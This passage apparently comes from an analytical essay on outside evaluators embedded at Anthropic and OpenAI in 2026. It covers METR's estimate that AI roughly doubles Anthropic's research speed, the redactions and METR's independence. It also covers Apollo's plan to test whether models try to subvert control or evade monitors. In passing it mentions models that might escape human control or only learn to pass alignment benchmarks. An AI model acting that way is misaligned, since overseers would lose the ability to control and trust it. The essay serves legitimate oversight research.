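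1. Evaluators are independent of the company, control what they write and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company has a limited time to redact, and may do so only to protect specified interests, such as security or intellectual property.
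4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even after reporting them.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to giving outside evaluators the access an employee has. OpenAI's falls short of that, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI does better on variety, with four organisations looking at different problems, while at Anthropic a single organisation has the deepest access.

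Transluce's terms also satisfy much of the condition about boards. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. However, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use such a power to keep out a critic.

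Both companies' redaction rights are broader than the signatories wanted. In its November assessment, METR describes Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information, and Transluce describes OpenAI's in similar terms. The signatories' letter would allow redactions only to protect certain interests and would limit how long the process takes.

Protection against retaliation is the weakest point. Transluce's published terms give it a way to complain, but they include no promise that OpenAI will renew the agreement or refrain from suing after a critical report. A safe harbour like the one researchers have proposed for outside testers would protect against lawsuits, but it wouldn't oblige a company to invite an evaluator back.

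The signatories also point to a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement of "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is less demanding than the letter, because the access required depends on the question. Six weeks with a handful of models might be enough to review a few tests, though it is far less access than a senior employee has. AEF-1 is therefore a good way to check whether a pilot can answer its question, but not whether the company allowed the right question. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work.

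### METR's report on how fast Anthropic is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, was the first big test of what the public can learn from deep access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models do much of the work of building their successors could advance faster than its safety measures.

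Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR formed its own judgement from this evidence and sent its draft to Anthropic for redaction. It also published a companion review of the relevant part of the risk report.

The main estimate, reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast. Most of the METR staff involved held this view, but METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it showed overall. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that every part of AI research at Anthropic has doubled in speed.

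METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

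At that speed, a year's progress would take about 185 days:

365 / 1.97 ≈ 185.3 days

At exactly twice the speed, it would take 182.5 days. A reader of the public report could easily have pictured a gap much larger than three days. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right, even though Anthropic's statement was consistent with its own central estimate. Making this correction required seeing both versions.

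In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

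The reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to make research twice as fast, a description of the method would help every competitor, and anyone who fears a race to build more powerful AI should also want it kept private. Anthropic also passes one of the checks suggested earlier for claims of secrecy, since it showed the evidence to a vetted evaluator. Outsiders still can't judge whether each redaction was necessary, because METR had to describe some of them vaguely to avoid revealing what they covered.

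Even honest redactions can mislead readers. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, of which seven suggest that the speed-up is more than twofold and three suggest that it is less. The company removes six of the seven because they reveal how it trains its models. Readers then see one piece of evidence for the larger speed-up and three for the smaller one, so those who judge for themselves will probably reach the wrong conclusion. They would do better to rely on the evaluator's summary, but that requires trusting the evaluator.

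METR had negotiated two rights that help. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it could say whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore check several things:

- whether METR's conclusions agree with Anthropic's public report
- which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see
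- whether the evidence that remains supports the conclusions drawn from it
- whether later events, such as the pace of Anthropic's releases, fit the estimate

Readers can't repeat METR's calculation, because the figures are private, or test another interpretation of the missing evidence. By the standard that Michaelov and colleagues set for research on language models, the estimate is not reproducible. It is closer to an expert's opinion after reading confidential files, but it is still much better than the company's word alone.

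Two changes could make such a report easier to check without quickly giving competitors anything useful. Anthropic could show the same evidence to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether they agreed with METR and how confident they were. It could also set a date for lifting each redaction, since a research method may be of little use to competitors after a year or two.

### METR's friends, funders and staff

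Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its opinion to count. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers flatly that it is not. The essay responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Gyges begins with social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

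The financial links are less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which would cost a lot at normal prices. It also received $10 million through a programme at the research institute RAND. Gyges traces that money to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. He suspects there was a tacit understanding that the grant would end up at METR but concedes he can't prove it.

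METR's published work is the best reply. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied on a small staff survey with vague questions and counted one missing answer as a "no". An evaluator that wanted to please friends at the company could have left this out. The November assessment was also unwelcome in some respects. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people called for new regulation.

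This record doesn't settle the objection. In both cases METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low, and a company can tolerate that kind of criticism. The real test would be a report that a model was too dangerous to keep using. Gyges sensibly suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The review would cost little compared with the benefit of settling the question.

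The team's small size is another problem. METR has about 35 employees, so the six at Anthropic are roughly a sixth of its staff, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six people can investigate a few questions thoroughly but can't watch everything the company does.

Gyges regards the lack of authority as the least of these objections, though it may be the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. METR can't order a company to delay a model or fix a fault, and its main power is to publish. In the undated *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Amodei's comparison with banks would be accurate only if a law gave evaluators their access, and no American law yet does.

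### Less access than Altman promised

The main complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also criticised the lack of access to Slack, where evaluators could have seen what employees told each other.

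Internal messages would be valuable to outside evaluators because they show what people knew at the time and whether staff followed the company's safety procedures when an alarm was raised. OpenAI has not given evaluators access to any of these messages. They also contain a lot of private and irrelevant material, so a company could reasonably limit evaluators to channels about training and safety.

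The company replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo's assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. If such an employee contacts Apollo first, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them, which is likely to discourage an employee with a serious concern.

TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR. Companies are entitled to protect their secrets, and an approved channel is normally the right way to share information with evaluators. But whatever happened in this case, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, including assessors OpenAI has invited. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible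 people within the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but he insists that it hasn't kept Altman's promise. It should become clearer in 2027 whether the programme is a first step or a retreat. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment early that year, with broader and deeper access. Transluce will also publish what access it requested during the pilot and what OpenAI refused. A lack of standards would not easily explain a long list of refusals.

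### Access without evidence that others can use

Even full access might not be enough, because nobody has reliable methods for measuring some of what evaluators are trying to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant can compare a company's books with accepted rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it.

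Cotra concludes that the evidence has to be public, along with the evaluators' judgement. Other researchers can then criticise and improve the methods. If the evidence stays private, the field learns what METR or Apollo believes but doesn't get better at checking whether they are right. This is a stronger objection to the redactions in METR's report than any doubt about METR's motives, because it would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator.

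Apollo's approach is a partial answer. It has turned its assignment at OpenAI into four claims that it can try to refute:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

A single documented attempt would refute the claim about internal use. Finding none would support the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough. The same applies to the tests and attacks, so Apollo Research's account of its own limits is as important as its findings. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain those limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo will publish two reports that include its methods and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may redact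 evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The arrangement would give other researchers a clear statement to argue with, even where they can't see all the evidence. It wouldn't give them enough material to work out better methods of their own, which is what Cotra wants most.

### Can a few insiders replace many outsiders?

The signatories of the letter describe embedded evaluation as "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers. They therefore reject the argument, which a company might make, that admitting a team of evaluators removes the need to give anyone else better access. Several signatories lead organisations that stand to gain influence from embedding, so they had little reason to understate what it can do. Transluce also says that its own pilot complements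 wider transparency and access and does not replace them.

The reason is that insiders and outsiders are good at finding different faults. Suppose one fault is visible only in the training records, and each of six insiders has a 30% chance of noticing it. Another fault appears only with an unusual prompt, which any one tester, inside or outside, has a 1% chance of trying. If everyone searches independently, the chances that somebody finds each fault are:

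| | Six embedded evaluators | 300 outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the training records | 1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88% | 0% |
| Fault triggered by an unusual prompt | 6% | 95% |

Either group alone would probably miss one of the faults, but together they would probably find both. The figures are invented, but the same is true whenever one fault takes private information to find and the other takes many different people. Six specialists in a San Francisco office are also unlikely to notice that a model gives bad medical advice in Swahili.

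Embedded evaluators also concentrate on a few large dangers, such as scheming and the automation of AI research. A report on OpenAI's largest training run doesn't help a sociologist who studies political bias or a teacher who wants to know how a chatbot treats struggling students. They need stable model versions and published instructions. Providing these costs a company far less than hosting a team of evaluators and reveals much less about its secrets.

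Embedded evaluators can still make outsiders' work easier. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. An embedded team could publish any test that needs only prompts, with the exact model version and settings, so that outsiders could rerun it. Transluce's public report will cover only released models, so outsiders could repeat at least some of its work as long as OpenAI keeps those models available.
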